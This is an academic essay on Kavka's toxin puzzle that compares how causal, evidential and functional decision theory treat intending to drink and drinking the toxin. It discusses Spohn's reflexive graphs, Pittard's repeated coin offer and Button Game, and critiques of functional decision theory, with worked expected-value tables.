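1. Tomorrow afternoon, whatever my balance is, I will be better off by c if I don't drink, so I won't drink.
2. I know this tonight, and I expect nothing to happen before then that would give me a reason to drink.
3. I cannot intend to do something that I am sure I won't do.
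4. So I don't intend to drink, and I can get the million only if the scanner makes a mistake. That chance is worth $10,000.

A follower of EDT can go through the same steps, because she too will decline to drink once she knows her balance. To avoid this, she would have to leave her account unchecked and also lose track of what she had intended at midnight, but Kavka's contract rules out forgetting the main facts of the situation.

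Decision theory provides only the prediction about what you will do in the afternoon. The claim that you cannot intend what you are sure you won't do is about the nature of intention. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (Levy 2009) uses a stronger premise, that you cannot intend what you rightly believe to be fundamentally irrational. The two claims have different implications for a stubborn person who carries out her plans even after they have stopped making sense. She may think that drinking will be a mistake and still expect to do it, so the weaker claim allows her to intend to drink. She would be glad of her stubbornness at midnight, but causal and evidential decision theory would both recommend against drinking when the afternoon came.

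Some philosophers reject the argument's first step. Levy calls their main premise the Rational Action Principle: if it is rational to intend an act in certain circumstances, it is rational to perform it when those circumstances come about. On this principle, intending to drink is rational because it earns a million dollars, so drinking would be rational too. David Gauthier supports this by comparing whole courses of action. Intending to drink and then drinking gives you $990,000, while doing neither gives you nothing.

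Levy rejects the principle. The payment is a reason to have the intention, but drinking doesn't earn any of it. He argues that regarding the intention as a promise to yourself doesn't help, because you made the promise for your own benefit and by the afternoon keeping it only hurts you. A defender of CDT has to agree with Levy here, because the theory counts only what an act brings about. Once the money is in your account, you can no longer choose the course that ends with nothing, so you are choosing between $990,000 if you drink and $1,000,000 if you don't. This argument is less persuasive against Gauthier, who thinks we should not assess acts one at a time.

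The recommendations at each time are as follows, with the value of drinking (or of having the intention) given first:

| Time and what you know | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | Have the intention, if you can ($981,000 against $9,900) | Have the intention, if you can ($981,000 against $9,900) |
| Next day, balance and earlier intention both unknown | Don't drink ($490,000 against $500,000) | Drink ($969,000 against $100,000) |
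| Next day, balance unknown, but you know you intended to drink | Don't drink ($980,000 against $990,000) | Don't drink ($980,000 against $990,000) |
| At the vial, money in your account | Don't drink ($990,000 against $1,000,000) | Don't drink ($990,000 against $1,000,000) |

Causal and evidential decision theory give different recommendations only when the agent knows neither whether he was paid nor what he intended. In Kavka's original puzzle, the agent knows by 10 a.m. whether he was paid, so both theories recommend not drinking.

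### What binding would change

Suppose you could make it certain before midnight that you would drink, and that this gave you a genuine intention to do so. You could then expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 − $10,000 = $980,000, compared with $10,000 if you couldn't bind yourself. Both theories therefore recommend paying up to $970,000 for a way to bind yourself. They agree because binding yourself comes before the scan and causes the scanner to find the intention. Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that you should commit yourself to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction.

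The penalty for not drinking could be small. If you had to forfeit $20,000 for leaving the toxin alone, you would have $980,000 after not drinking and $990,000 after drinking. Both theories would therefore recommend drinking, and you could foresee this at midnight. You would never have to pay the forfeit. Any penalty above $10,000 has this effect, so it doesn't need to be as severe as the hitman in Kavka's story.

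Promises are a less reliable way to form the intention. Pittard imagines an agent called Verity who promises her sister that she will drink. Once Verity has won the money, her sister doesn't want her to get ill and urges her not to drink. The promise then no longer seems an adequate reason to drink, and if Verity foresees this at midnight, the promise won't help her form the intention. That is why Kavka's version of the suggestion specifies a promise to someone who would not release you from it.

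Schwarz uses "binding yourself" in a stricter sense than setting up a penalty. He means turning your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision. A rational person who had bound herself this way might one-box or drink the toxin, but she would not have decided to when the time came. Some forms of this binding might not earn the million, because the scanner detects intentions. Pittard mentions planting a chip in your brain that compels you to drink. With the chip in place, you could be certain that you would drink and still not intend to.

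Willpower is no substitute for chips and forfeits if you follow standard decision theory. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes having extra options, which take you directly to the result of a plan, from having the resolve to carry out any plan you make. Only the extra options help someone who follows standard decision theory. If her plan accords with the theory, she would have carried it out anyway. If it violates the theory, she cannot carry it out and still follow the theory. In the toxin puzzle, someone who used willpower to carry out a midnight plan to drink would no longer be following CDT when she drank in the afternoon.

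Kavka's agent hears about the offer before midnight, but to prepare for offers you can't foresee, you would have to commit in advance to a general way of acting. Schwarz doubts that this would make you richer. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only if she finds that you would take both boxes in the original problem. Similarly, a billionaire could reward people who would refuse to drink Kavka's toxin. You can't tell which disposition will make you richer unless you know which kind of offer you are more likely to get.

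Missing out on the money may not count against CDT and EDT. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne think that in some situations rational people do badly only because they cannot bind themselves. In one of their examples, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Each piece is worth having, whatever she does about the others, but if she takes infinitely many she will be expelled from Eden. She takes them all and ends up nine units of utility worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could have bound herself, she could have taken a finite number and stayed. Meacham derives a general principle from this view, that a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for people who cannot bind themselves, and argues that we should reject the principle. If he is right, Kavka's contract does not excuse the two theories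 for leaving their followers with a chance worth $10,000, when the offer is worth $980,000 to anyone who could commit to drinking.

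## Testing two arguments for drinking that rest on causation

Standard causal decision theory (CDT) favours intending at midnight to drink the toxin, but not drinking it in the afternoon. Wolfgang Spohn and John Pittard both try to justify drinking by what your decision causes. Spohn argues that a follower of CDT should drink in Kavka's original case. Pittard agrees with Kavka about the original case, but thinks a rational person would drink if the billionaire kept repeating a slightly different offer.

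### Spohn's graphs

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to keep CDT and still collect the money. He had been a committed two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before he published this argument. Two-boxers explain their smaller winnings by saying that Newcomb's game rewards irrationality, and he came to find this answer self-pitying. He thinks the toxin puzzle makes his case more clearly than Newcomb's problem does, and he had already applied the same idea to the toxin puzzle and then to Newcomb's problem in an earlier paper on game theory. In his version the prize is $10,000 and you drink at noon, but the argument doesn't depend on the amounts, so M and c keep their values here.

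In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly influences the second. The ordinary graph of the toxin puzzle has four variables: whether you drink, how you feel afterwards, the scanner's reading and whether you are paid. One arrow runs from drinking to how you feel, and another from the reading to the payment. No arrow connects the two pairs, so drinking can only make you ill, and CDT recommends against it.

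Your intention does not appear in this graph. An ordinary decision graph contains the things you consider when you decide, but not the decision itself. Spohn therefore adds the decision as a separate variable, which stands for the whole state of mind, including beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention. He calls the result a reflexive decision graph because it represents your own deciding as one of the causes.

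The recommendation then depends on when you decide. If you decide only at noon, in front of the glass, your decision influences whether you drink but comes too late to influence the scanner, so you should decide not to drink. But the offer pays for a decision made by midnight. In the graph for that case, the decision comes first, with one arrow to the scanner's reading and another to the drinking. Deciding to drink is worth $980,000 and deciding not to is worth $10,000, the same values as with and without a way to bind yourself. Every arrow runs forward in time, so a causal theorist can accept the calculation. Spohn concludes that you should decide to drink, and then drink.

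He treats Newcomb's problem the same way, but there he has to assume that you were committed to taking one box before you had heard of the game. He admits that this sounds strange, and compares the commitment to your belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which you held before anyone asked. He doesn't need this assumption for the toxin puzzle, because the billionaire asks for an early decision and gives you time to make it.

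### The arrow from drinking to the scanner

Spohn also wants drinking to be the best act in an ordinary graph, with no variable for the decision. To get this result, he removes the decision from the reflexive graph in two steps.

The first step preserves the connections that ran through the missing variable. If that variable was a common cause of two others, this step adds an arrow from the earlier one to the later one. The second step deletes every arrow that ends at an act, because you set the act yourself when you choose. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the same deletion to model interventions.) In the toxin puzzle, the first step would add an arrow from the midnight reading to the drinking at noon, and the second would delete it, returning you to the graph in which the two are unconnected.

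Spohn therefore changes the first step. He always draws the new arrows from the act to the decision's other effects, even when those effects came first. This leaves an arrow from drinking at noon to what the scanner read the night before, which he calls a "shadow arrow". When a graph leaves variables out, an arrow may stand for a hidden common cause. This one stands for the decision you made before midnight, so it doesn't mean that drinking changes the past. On the new graph, drinking is worth $980,000 and not drinking is worth $10,000, the same values as on the graph that included the decision.

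| Graph | Arrows | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Drinking → illness; reading → payment | Don't drink |
| Decision at noon | As above, plus decision → drinking | Don't drink |
| Decision before midnight | As above, plus decision → reading | Drink |
| Early decision removed | Ordinary graph, plus drinking → reading | Drink |

Spohn has an argument for this change, which may look ad hoc. Suppose a second scanner picked up traces of the same decision on the evening after you drank. The unmodified rule would keep the arrow from drinking to the evening reading but delete any arrow between drinking and the midnight reading. The two readings have the same cause, and Spohn sees no reason why their timing should matter. He is right that treating the scanners differently would be odd. But a defender of standard CDT can treat them alike by deleting both arrows, since drinking causes neither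 reading.

An arrow of this kind makes drinking count for what it indicates, which looks like evidential decision theory (EDT). Spohn replies that he accepts such evidence only where the decision itself is the common cause. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, he thinks you may smoke. But if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, he thinks you should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. Ellery Eells, whose tickle defence leads to two-boxing, had argued for a common cause that precedes the agent's intention. In Spohn's graph nothing precedes the decision, so your decision determines what the scanner finds.

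Spohn, in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, still defends CDT and takes it to imply that an act can be evidence only for what it causes. The decision to drink causes the midnight reading, so by that standard the reading is a reason to decide to drink but not a reason to drink. The argument supports drinking only if the decision and the act cannot be separated.

### Whether you can settle the matter at midnight

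Spohn makes them inseparable by definition. To be decided, in his sense, you must intend to keep to the decision, refuse to reconsider it, and not even think that you might. At noon you then drink the toxin without further thought. His formal theory allows each act only one decision as its cause. He considers a woman who sincerely intends to marry and two weeks later, for good reasons, no longer wants to. An observer can say that she decided twice about the same wedding, but Spohn holds that if she had foreseen the second decision when she made the first, the first would not have been a decision.

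If you do start to wonder at noon whether to drink, your midnight decision has already affected the scanner. Any decision you make now influences only whether you drink, and drinking makes you worse off by c, so you have no causal reason to drink. If you remember what you decided at midnight, drinking isn't even evidence that you were paid, by the reasoning of the tickle defence. Spohn can accept all of this and reply that someone who expected to be wondering at noon never made the early decision, so the second graph in the table, rather than the third, describes her.

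This makes Spohn's disagreement with standard CDT smaller than it first appears. Standard CDT already implies that the intention is worth having. Spohn adds that a rational person can acquire it simply by deciding, with no promise, penalty or hypnotist, which Kavka denies. The graph with the early decision shows what would follow if you could make that decision, but it doesn't show that you can.

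High value alone doesn't make a plan available. Spohn's *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* gives the example of his lost glasses. The ideal plan would be to search the office if he left them in the office and the fridge if he left them in the fridge, but he can't follow it because he doesn't know where they are. The same caution applies to the plan of deciding at midnight and never looking back, although the obstacle in the toxin puzzle isn't ignorance.

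There is some reason to think people can do this. Spohn points out that he often goes to bed with a plan and simply carries it out the next morning, and that people settle their holidays months ahead. We usually reopen a plan when something unexpected happens, and in the toxin puzzle nothing does. At midnight you already foresee that by noon the money will be in your account, the glass will be full, and drinking will be pointless.

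If you reconsider an ordinary plan, such as a holiday on the morning you leave, you will normally find it still worth carrying out. But you would abandon the decision to drink if you reconsidered it, and you know this when you make it. Kavka's agent is also a reflective person who has spent the evening on this problem, so it is hard to believe he won't think about it again at noon.

The payoffs do not favour a ban on reconsidering either. If you had the intention at midnight but a 10 per cent chance of changing your mind, the intention would be worth $981,000, $1,000 more than if you were sure to drink. A change of mind that you did not foresee would leave you better off. The ban is useful only because, on Spohn's account, the scanner would have no decision to find without it.

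The theory is also incomplete here. A complete reflexive model needs a rule for determining which acts are rational in each situation the agent might face. Spohn writes of this rule, "I don't know, and I think nobody knows." He expects it to start with the last decision and work backwards, as in sophisticated choice, where you predict your later choices and plan around them. But he also wants it to let you settle several acts at once, which brings in some of resolute choice, where you carry out a plan because you adopted it.

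Spohn says that the gap doesn't affect his verdict on the toxin, because his model of the puzzle contains only one decision and one act. But whether there is only one decision is the main point in dispute. If we add a second decision at noon, the backward procedure he sketches starts there. Not drinking is better by c at that point, so the agent at midnight has to plan on not drinking, as Kavka said. Spohn reaches the opposite verdict because his model leaves out the noon decision.

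### Pittard's coin

In Pittard's version, the prize depends on what Verity would do, so no one has to read her intentions. A billionaire tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she gets no money, but he offers her a toxin that causes a minute's nausea, which she may drink or leave. If it lands tails, there is no toxin, and she gets a million dollars if and only if she would have drunk it had the coin landed heads. She therefore faces the toxin only when she has already missed the prize. Pittard thinks Kavka's reasoning applies unchanged if the billionaire makes the offer only once. Verity has nothing to gain by drinking on heads, so she wouldn't drink, and therefore she can't win on tails.

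Pittard devised the case to address a problem in theology. One explanation says that God permits the harm people do because we are responsible for each other only if God would not step in when we choose badly. Yet once somebody has chosen badly, letting the harm happen no longer serves a purpose. God then seems to be in Verity's position after heads, with the harm as the toxin. But people make such choices all the time, so Pittard asks what Verity should do if she expects the billionaire to repeat the offer a large but indefinite number of times.

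Under EDT, she should drink. Suppose the first toss lands heads. Any later toss that lands heads will put her in the same situation, and she knows that she always makes the rational choice, so if she drinks now she can be sure that she would drink then. Each further toss is worth $495,000 on average to someone who would drink and nothing to someone who wouldn't. This keeps c at $10,000, which is a lot for a minute's nausea. Drinking now therefore has the higher evidential value if the chance of at least one more toss is above about 2 per cent.

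The number of tosses has to be indefinite. If Verity knew that a toss was the last, she would have no reason to drink on heads, and so could not win on tails. She would then have no reason to drink on the toss before it either, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier toss.

CDT requires a causal connection between drinking now and what she would do later, not just an evidential one, and Pittard tentatively suggests that there is one. When a fully rational person decides on reflection to do something, she endorses doing the same in every situation she regards as relevantly similar. That endorsement may persist and cause her to drink on later tosses. To separate this from the evidential argument, he imagines that the billionaire erases her memory after each toss and restores her brain to its earlier state. Her endorsement then couldn't affect her later choices, so the causal reason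 would disappear, but her choice would be just as good evidence as before.

Much depends on which situations count as similar. Pittard imagines that on one toss, announced in advance, the toxin is red and causes two minutes of nausea instead of one. Verity would refuse to drink it, because drinking only the ordinary toxins will earn her just as much in future. She therefore cannot win that toss. Pittard argues that she could not make an exception of an ordinary toss, such as the fourteenth, in the same way, because nothing sets it apart from the others. In skipping it, she would be adopting a rule of skipping whichever toxin was in front of her, and someone with that rule never drinks and never wins.

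Even if the endorsement does cause later drinking, standard CDT still gives no reason to drink, because it evaluates an act by the difference it makes. An act can cause something without making any difference to whether it happens. In Pittard's example, your garden needs water before tomorrow's heatwave, but you know that heavy rain is coming tonight. If you water the garden today, you only give it water it would have got anyway. Verity's later choices will depend on the benefits and drawbacks she faces then, and her first choice doesn't change these. If drinking is rational, she will drink next time even if she lapses and doesn't drink today.

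This holds only for someone who is sure to be rational. For most people, doing something once makes them at least a little more likely to do it again. With 100 more tosses to come, one extra percentage point in Verity's chance of drinking on heads is worth 100 × 0.01 × $495,000 = $495,000, so an increase of about 0.02 percentage points would cover the cost of drinking now. An ordinary person facing the repeated offer would therefore probably have a reason to drink that standard CDT accepts. Pittard's dispute with the theory is thus about perfectly rational agents.

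### The Button Game

Pittard responds by attacking what he calls the Difference-Making Principle. According to this principle, if you are certain that a result will happen whatever you do, its being good gives you no reason to help bring it about. Standard CDT implies the principle, and Pittard thinks the Button Game refutes it.

Gavin and Hilda are in separate rooms, each with a large red button, and they can't communicate. If at least one of them presses, each wins $1 million. If neither does, they get nothing. Pressing gives a mildly painful but harmless shock. Both are perfectly rational, and each is certain that the other is. If *s* is what avoiding the shock is worth, Gavin's results are:

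| | Hilda presses | Hilda doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin presses | $1,000,000 − *s* | $1,000,000 − *s* |
| Gavin doesn't press | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Pittard concludes that CDT has no stable verdict on whether Gavin should press, even though it seems obvious that he should. Suppose that pressing is the rational choice. Gavin is then certain that Hilda will press and that he will get the million dollars whatever he does. By the Difference-Making Principle, the money gives him no reason to press, while the shock gives him a reason not to, so pressing isn't rational. Leaving the button alone isn't rational either, because if it were, Hilda would leave hers alone too, and Gavin could win the million by pressing.

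This argument requires certainty, which is missing from an earlier case by the philosopher Andy Egan that Pittard uses for comparison. In Egan's case, Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would welcome the result if he survived, and he is confident that he is not a psychopath, but only a psychopath would be likely to press the button. Pressing it seems irrational. The Difference-Making Principle doesn't strictly apply to Paul, because he is not completely certain that he isn't a psychopath.

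A causal theorist can therefore reply that Gavin should not be certain either. Let *h* be the probability that Hilda doesn't press. Pressing is worth $1,000,000 − *s*, and not pressing is worth (1 − *h*) × $1,000,000. Pressing is better when

*h* > *s* / $1,000,000

If avoiding the shock is worth $100, Gavin should press when the chance that Hilda won't is more than 1 in 10,000. Even if it were worth $10,000, a chance of just over 1 per cent would be enough. So with any realistic doubt about Hilda, CDT gives the answer everyone expects, which is that Gavin should press.

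The reply can also challenge Pittard's inference that Hilda will certainly press, which assumes that pressing is the only rational choice. If both choices are rational, Gavin can be certain that Hilda is rational without being certain of what she will do. Suppose there is a $100 shock and each player thinks there is exactly one chance in 10,000 that the other won't press. Pressing and not pressing are then both worth $999,900, so neither choice is a mistake. These beliefs are stable, and they make it almost certain that somebody presses. But CDT then permits Gavin to press without requiring it, whereas Pittard thinks it is clear that he should.

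Pittard can also point out that Hilda will press only because pressing is a good idea, whereas the rain will come whether or not watering the garden is a good idea. Any argument that persuaded Gavin not to press would also persuade Hilda, and they would both lose the million. This is a serious objection to letting Gavin treat her choice as fixed while he decides, but it applies only if the two are known to reason alike, and a causal theorist will still say that Gavin can choose only for himself.

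Accepting Pittard's verdict on the Button Game would not settle Verity's case. Gavin's press is enough to win the money if Hilda fails to press, but Verity's drinking now is no substitute for what she would do on a later toss. If she came to doubt that she would drink next time, the doubt would give her a reason to drink today only if drinking today made it more likely that she would drink then. So the causal theorist's reply gives Gavin a reason to press but gives Verity no reason to drink.

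Rejecting the Difference-Making Principle would remove one objection to Verity's drinking, but Pittard would still need his suggestion that her endorsement causes her to drink on later tosses. This is quite plausible for an ordinary person, and standard CDT can already account for it. It is less clear what the endorsement would add for a perfectly rational person, who would see the same reasons afresh each time. In Kavka's original case, the billionaire makes a single offer and has already paid by the afternoon, so an endorsement could not secure a later payment.

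## Applying functional decision theory

Spohn and Pittard both looked for something that drinking the toxin, or deciding to drink it, would cause. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you consider what else depends on the calculation you are doing as you decide, even if there is no causal link. In the toxin puzzle, this may include your state of mind at midnight, and therefore whether you get the million dollars.

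### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares define the theory's recommendation like this:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act *a* that maximizes E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*)]

P is a probability distribution representing your beliefs, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is what you have observed. V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value. Pearl's *do* operation models an intervention. It sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged.

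The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the equation. On the left, it is the act that the theory recommends. On the right, it is a variable in your model of the world that stands for the output of the calculation you are now carrying out. The definition is not viciously circular, because you can have a variable for a result you don't know yet.

In the same notation, a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) maximizes E[V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = x]. She intervenes on her physical act, while a follower of FDT intervenes on the output of her decision function. The FDT follower's graph therefore needs arrows for logical dependence as well as for causes. Soares and Levinstein (2017) summarize the contrast in *Cheating Death in Damascus*: "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

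The theories also treat observations differently, and their verdicts on drinking the toxin depend on this difference. A follower of CDT conditions on what she has seen. Once the million is in her account, she gives it probability 1 whatever act she considers. A follower of FDT uses the observation only to identify which variable to set, and does not condition on it. If she has seen the money, she sets the output of her decision function for the input "paid", but she still gives weight to the possibility that no money arrived.

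Yudkowsky and Soares state this rule explicitly, although one formula in their discussion of the transparent Newcomb problem includes the term "OBS = full", which would mean conditioning on the full box. Their arithmetic doesn't condition on it. They value one-boxing at $990,000 plus at most $10, and the $10 comes from cases in which the agent finds the box empty. By the same method, two-boxing is worth at most $11,000. An agent who conditioned on seeing a full box would compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000 and take both boxes. In the toxin puzzle, an agent who conditioned on her bank balance would likewise not drink the toxin, whatever her graph looked like.

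### Subjunctive dependence

The graph has to show which events depend on your decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each depends subjunctively on that function, even if neither system affects the other. For example, working calculators in Paris and Tokyo will both show 7336 if you ask them to add 6288 and 1048. If a scribe writes down what the Paris calculator shows, her note also depends on the sum, so causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are only correlated, because buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Errors weaken subjunctive dependence without removing it, so an imperfect model of you can still depend on your decision function.

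FDT's forerunner was Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. His *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* says to choose "as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement", including every other instance and simulation of it. It already uses a graph with a node for the output of your decision. One unsolved problem it lists is how to draw the graph when one computation reasons about another without simulating it exactly. The agent in the toxin puzzle reasons this way when she wonders at midnight what she will do the next afternoon.

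### From the vial back to midnight

Neither of the two papers on FDT discusses the toxin puzzle, so this section applies their definitions to it. It assumes that the scanner looks for an intention to drink on finding the money, the more lenient reading of the billionaire's offer.

You are sitting in front of the vial and have seen the million in your account. The variable you set is F, the output of your decision function for that situation, which can be "drink" or "don't drink".

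Your act depends on F. The scanner's reading depends on F only if your midnight state does, because the scanner reports that state much as the scribe reports the calculator's display. There is a good case that it does. Kavka's agent finds out what he can intend by working out what he will do in the afternoon, so in effect he computes F several hours early. If the calculation had come out the other way, he could have formed the intention.

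In Kavka's argument, the agent fails because he can't intend to drink the toxin if he believes he won't drink it. FDT relies on this same link between intending and drinking. The agent himself predicts whether he will drink, so the scanner doesn't have to.

Suppose that this forecast is always right and that the intention always follows it. With a scanner that is 99 per cent accurate, setting F to each value gives:

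| F | Chance of payment | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 0.99 | 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $10,000) = $980,100 |
| Don't drink | 0.01 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |

FDT recommends drinking, which is worth about $970,000 more than not drinking. The value of drinking is $100 higher than the value of binding yourself to drink, because F controls what you do only if you find the money. If the scanner has missed your intention, you can leave the toxin alone.

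Functional decision theory gives you a reason to drink the toxin even when you already have the money. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about an agent in Newcomb's problem who is nearly certain that the opaque box is full. When she considers taking both boxes, she imagines her decision function having a different output, and the prediction changing with it. Likewise, when you consider refusing the toxin, you imagine that at midnight you foresaw your refusal, could not form the intention, and woke up to find no money. This argument assumes that your reasoning at midnight and at the vial are the same calculation done twice, but it doesn't require drinking to send a signal into the past.

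A follower of FDT could then form the intention without a hitman or a hypnotist. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that ordinary rational agents could not form it just by deciding to drink. A follower of FDT has a reason to drink, which comes from what depends on her decision function. Kavka would not count this as a reason, because it does not come from anything that drinking achieves.

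### How much dependence is enough

People do not forecast their own decisions perfectly. Let *d* be the probability that your midnight state tracks F, meaning that you have the intention if F is "drink" and lack it if F is "don't drink". Otherwise something unrelated to F, such as your mood, settles the matter, and gives you the intention with probability *b*. Then:

P(intention | F is "drink") = *d* + (1 − *d*)*b*

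P(intention | F is "don't drink") = (1 − *d*)*b*

The difference is *d*. Having the intention raises the chance of payment from 1 − p to p, so setting F to "drink" raises it by *d*(2p − 1). Drinking costs at most c. FDT therefore recommends drinking if

*d*(2p − 1)M > c

This condition is exact for someone who must drink whether or not she has been paid. If she drinks only after finding the money, the expected cost is *c* multiplied by the chance of payment, so drinking can be the better output even at somewhat lower values of *d*. The table uses the full cost *c*.

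| *d* | Gain from setting F to "drink" (p = 0.99) | Scanner accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $970,000 | Above 0.505 |
| 0.5 | $480,000 | Above 0.51 |
| 0.1 | $88,000 | Above 0.55 |
| 0.01 | −$200 | None is high enough |
| 0 | −$10,000 | None is high enough |

With a 99 per cent accurate scanner, the threshold for *d* is only about 0.01, because the million is a hundred times the cost of the illness. With perfect tracking, the scanner needs to be right just over half the time.

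Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such thresholds can reverse a recommendation. In one of their cases, a blackmailer can start a program that will cost you $1,000,000 unless you send her $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts that you will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009, refusing costs you $900 on average, so you should refuse even with the letter in your hand. At an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100, and you should pay. (They print 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

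*d* is easily confused with follow-through, the probability that someone who intends to drink does drink. Suppose some people become reckless at midnight, the scanner counts this as an intention, and nine in ten of them are still reckless enough the next day to drink without thinking. Their follow-through is 0.9, but *d* is 0 because their midnight state does not depend on what they would decide if they thought about it at the vial. Unlike FDT, evidential decision theory (EDT) could recommend drinking to someone who knew neither her balance nor her midnight state, simply because drinkers are usually rich.

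### Feelings, dispositions and changes of mind

If the scanner responds to a passing feeling of resolve, which you can produce regardless of what you will decide later, payment doesn't depend on F. Given that you have the feeling, "drink" is worth 0.99 × $990,000 = $980,100 and "don't drink" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. FDT therefore recommends producing the feeling at midnight and not drinking the toxin the next day, as does CDT.

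A state that is more than a feeling but less than an explicit forecast is harder to classify. Two cases from Soares and Levinstein help. The first is Egan's case of the button that kills all psychopaths. They assume that whether you are a psychopath is a matter of what you would do in various circumstances, which your decision algorithm determines. The trait is already fixed, but it still depends subjunctively on what you decide, so a follower of FDT reasons that she would be a psychopath if she pressed the button, and she doesn't press it.

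In the other case, you are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people much more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. Missing loses 30 units of utility, and hitting gains 10. The lesion can influence what you do, but it cannot change the output of FDT's formula, which is a fixed function of its inputs. In Soares and Levinstein's version, the lesion therefore works by sometimes overriding the function. When the function is in control, the correlation between shooting and having the lesion is irrelevant, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 units, and FDT recommends it.

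If intentions are dispositions to act for reasons, as Kavka thinks, the intention to drink is like being a psychopath in the first case. Having it partly consists in being disposed to drink when the time comes, so *d* should be fairly high. If the intention is just a mental push that makes drinking more likely whatever you conclude at the vial, it is more like the lesion, and you should not drink the toxin. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that we could also model psychopathy as they model the lesion. The formula does not determine which model is right, so we need an account of intention before we can draw the graph for the toxin puzzle.

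Dispositions can also change overnight. Someone might go to bed convinced of CDT, receive the million through a scanner error, and convert to FDT the next morning. Her midnight state came from a different way of deciding and would have been the same whatever her new decision function recommended, so FDT gives her no reason to drink. It recommends drinking only to people who were already using FDT at midnight or who foresaw then that they would be using it by the afternoon.

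Spohn reaches the same recommendation by drawing an arrow from drinking to the midnight reading. The arrow stands for a single decision that causes both, so his argument fails if you decide afresh at noon. With subjunctive dependence, you can deliberate at midnight and again at the vial, and the two deliberations agree because they compute the same function.

### Whether a brain state depends on your decision

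These calculations take *d* as given, and some critics doubt that there is any fact about what it is. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor can do well without running anything like your algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take both, she may only need to know where you come from. On the most natural reading, FDT would treat this as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes, even though the intuitive case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. (MacAskill also objects that FDT can recommend an act you know to be worse, an objection that updateless decision theory faces too.)

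Engineers could build a toxin scanner in a similar way. They could record people's brain activity at midnight, see who drank the toxin the next day, and program the device to look for whatever patterns the drinkers had in common. The scanner would not model anyone's reasoning, but its reading would still depend on F if the patterns were traces of people working out what they will do, rather than just signs of temperament.

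The objection therefore applies mainly to the agent. At midnight you have to imagine the vial and the bank balance, and you may skip steps you would take the next day. To treat the two deliberations as the same calculation, we need a standard of similarity between algorithms. Soares and Levinstein say that FDT requires such a standard and that nobody has a full theory of it.

Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied in the comments on MacAskill's critique that dependence can be partial. Suppose 10 per cent of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and this has something to do with why you, a Scot, take both boxes. If you decided differently, they might too. Demski accepts that this may be too little to change the prediction, and he is not sure one-boxing is right against such a weak predictor.

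Partial dependence helps the argument more in the toxin puzzle, where *d* only has to exceed 0.01. Even a rough midnight forecast would probably be close enough. But we still need a reason to set *d* at, say, 0.3 rather than zero. A record of who intended to drink and who drank would not provide one, because it would only establish a correlation, and the theory's main claimed advantage is that it distinguishes dependence from correlation.

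MacAskill also describes a series of cases in which a physical process like the lesion gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change must switch FDT's recommendation from two boxes to one, which he finds implausible. Demski answers that any theory based on expected value has such switches, since an option worth 0.999 loses to one worth 1 until a small change reverses their order. The condition for drinking supports him, because the gain from drinking shrinks steadily as *d* falls and is close to zero near the threshold. But this reply works only if dependence comes in degrees. If two processes either compute the same function or don't, a gain of $970,000 becomes a loss of $10,000 in a single step.

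A deeper worry is that there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same algorithm if its meaning is reversed there. He thinks the choice of interpretation is arbitrary, and therefore so is the claim that a predictor has run your algorithm. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this arbitrariness, but he thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for example to say which organisms are suffering.

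This worry is less pressing for the toxin puzzle than for Newcomb's problem. In the toxin puzzle, both deliberations take place in the same brain and use the same concepts, so an interpretation that fits the afternoon's deliberation plausibly fits the previous night's too. Matching your brain to someone else's model of it, as in Newcomb's problem, is more arbitrary. But odder interpretations remain possible, including MacAskill's example of a part of the US economy that happens to mirror your algorithm.

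### Supposing a different output

Even if the midnight and afternoon deliberations compute the same function, F, FDT requires you to suppose that F has an output it does not have. If F outputs "drink", that is a mathematical fact, and supposing that F outputs "don't drink" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336.

Schwarz argues that we have no good model of such suppositions. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By this standard, if F had been "don't drink", the scanner would both have found an intention to drink and not have found one. Your probabilities would also be incoherent, because you would be certain of basic arithmetic but not of everything that follows from it.

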